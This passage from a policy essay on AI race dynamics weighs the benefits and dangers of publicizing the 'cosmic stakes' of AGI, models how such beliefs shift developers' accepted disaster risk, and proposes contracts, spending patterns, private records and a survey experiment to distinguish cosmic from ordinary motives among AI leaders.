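The argument for publicizing the cosmic stakes is that people could then bargain over them. People cannot ask for a share of something they have never heard of, and an agreement is easiest while nobody knows who will win. Musk, Altman and Hassabis already think about settling space, so silence mainly keeps the subject from the governments and citizens who might limit them. Drexler hopes abundance will make fighting look absurd, which also depends on decision-makers seeing how much there could be to share.

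The case against is that ruthless people might hear only that the winner takes everything. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) calls this kind of danger an "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to an idea raises the risk even though the idea is already public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read essay of June 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety. The congressional commission made its Manhattan Project recommendation five months later. The timing does not prove that the essay influenced the commission, but it shows that the call to compete fits into policy more easily than the call to use the lead for safety.

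Publicity could also backfire by inviting ridicule. Amodei worries about this, and the AI Futures Project kept galaxy auctions out of its main text for this reason.

The effect of the message depends largely on how people interpret it. The developer in the earlier example accepted a 2.8 percent risk before it believed in a cosmic prize. With that belief, it accepted 16.4 percent if it expected the loser to get nothing and 1 percent if it expected plenty for everyone. Across many such developers, the average accepted risk falls only if about 89 percent or more expect plenty for everyone. Even that share may not be enough, because one reckless runner-up can force a careful leader to hurry.

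The result is different for people who already believe that the winner takes everything. Their limit starts at 16.4 percent, and learning about abundance can only lower it. This is a reason to tell the heads of AI companies how little of the cosmos a generous settlement would take, and how the loser could be sure of receiving it. Officials who have never considered the galaxies don't need this reassurance, and a proposal to them about the Moon or data centers would carry less risk.

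### How to tell a cosmic motive from an ordinary one

Cosmic and ordinary motives usually lead to the same behavior, because anyone who wants to settle Mars or rule the galaxies first needs money and has to avoid losing on Earth. Useful evidence therefore has to come from choices where the two motives would lead to different behavior.

A government could present such a choice by asking every AI company to sign a binding contract giving up any exclusive claim beyond the solar system. A company that cared only about profits in this century would lose nothing by signing, so a determined refusal would suggest that it had longer-term aims. But its lawyers might advise against signing such an unusual contract, and a signature would prove little if the company expected to be strong enough to break the contract later. Spending would be harder to fake, because a lab that funded interstellar probes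 instead of its next model would be giving up income for a distant aim. Spending on orbital data centers would be weaker evidence, since they can serve customers.

Private papers are better evidence of motives than speeches, because their writers were not trying to impress the public. The best example so far is the 2017 emails, which show both fear that a rival would establish a dictatorship and a wish to build a city on Mars. But the emails became public through a lawsuit between the people involved, each of whom chose what to emphasize, and they cover only one company, before it had a product. No comparable record is public for the leaders of China's AI program or for the White House.

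An experiment could measure how people's willingness to take risks changes when they believe that AGI decides who controls the cosmos. Researchers would describe the same race to three randomly assigned groups of officials and company staff, then ask what risk of disaster each person would accept to win. One group would read that the winner gains the largest economy, another that the winner controls the reachable galaxies forever, and the last that the winner controls the galaxies but the loser has a secure share. The experiment would need nearly 400 people per group to detect a rise from 40 to 50 percent in the proportion who choose to hurry. Few governments would let 1,200 officials take part, so the first version would probably have to use staff from think tanks and AI companies.

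Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Researchers who study race rhetoric look at whether leaders describe AI as a contest between states, which cannot distinguish a desire to control the cosmos from a desire to stay ahead of China.
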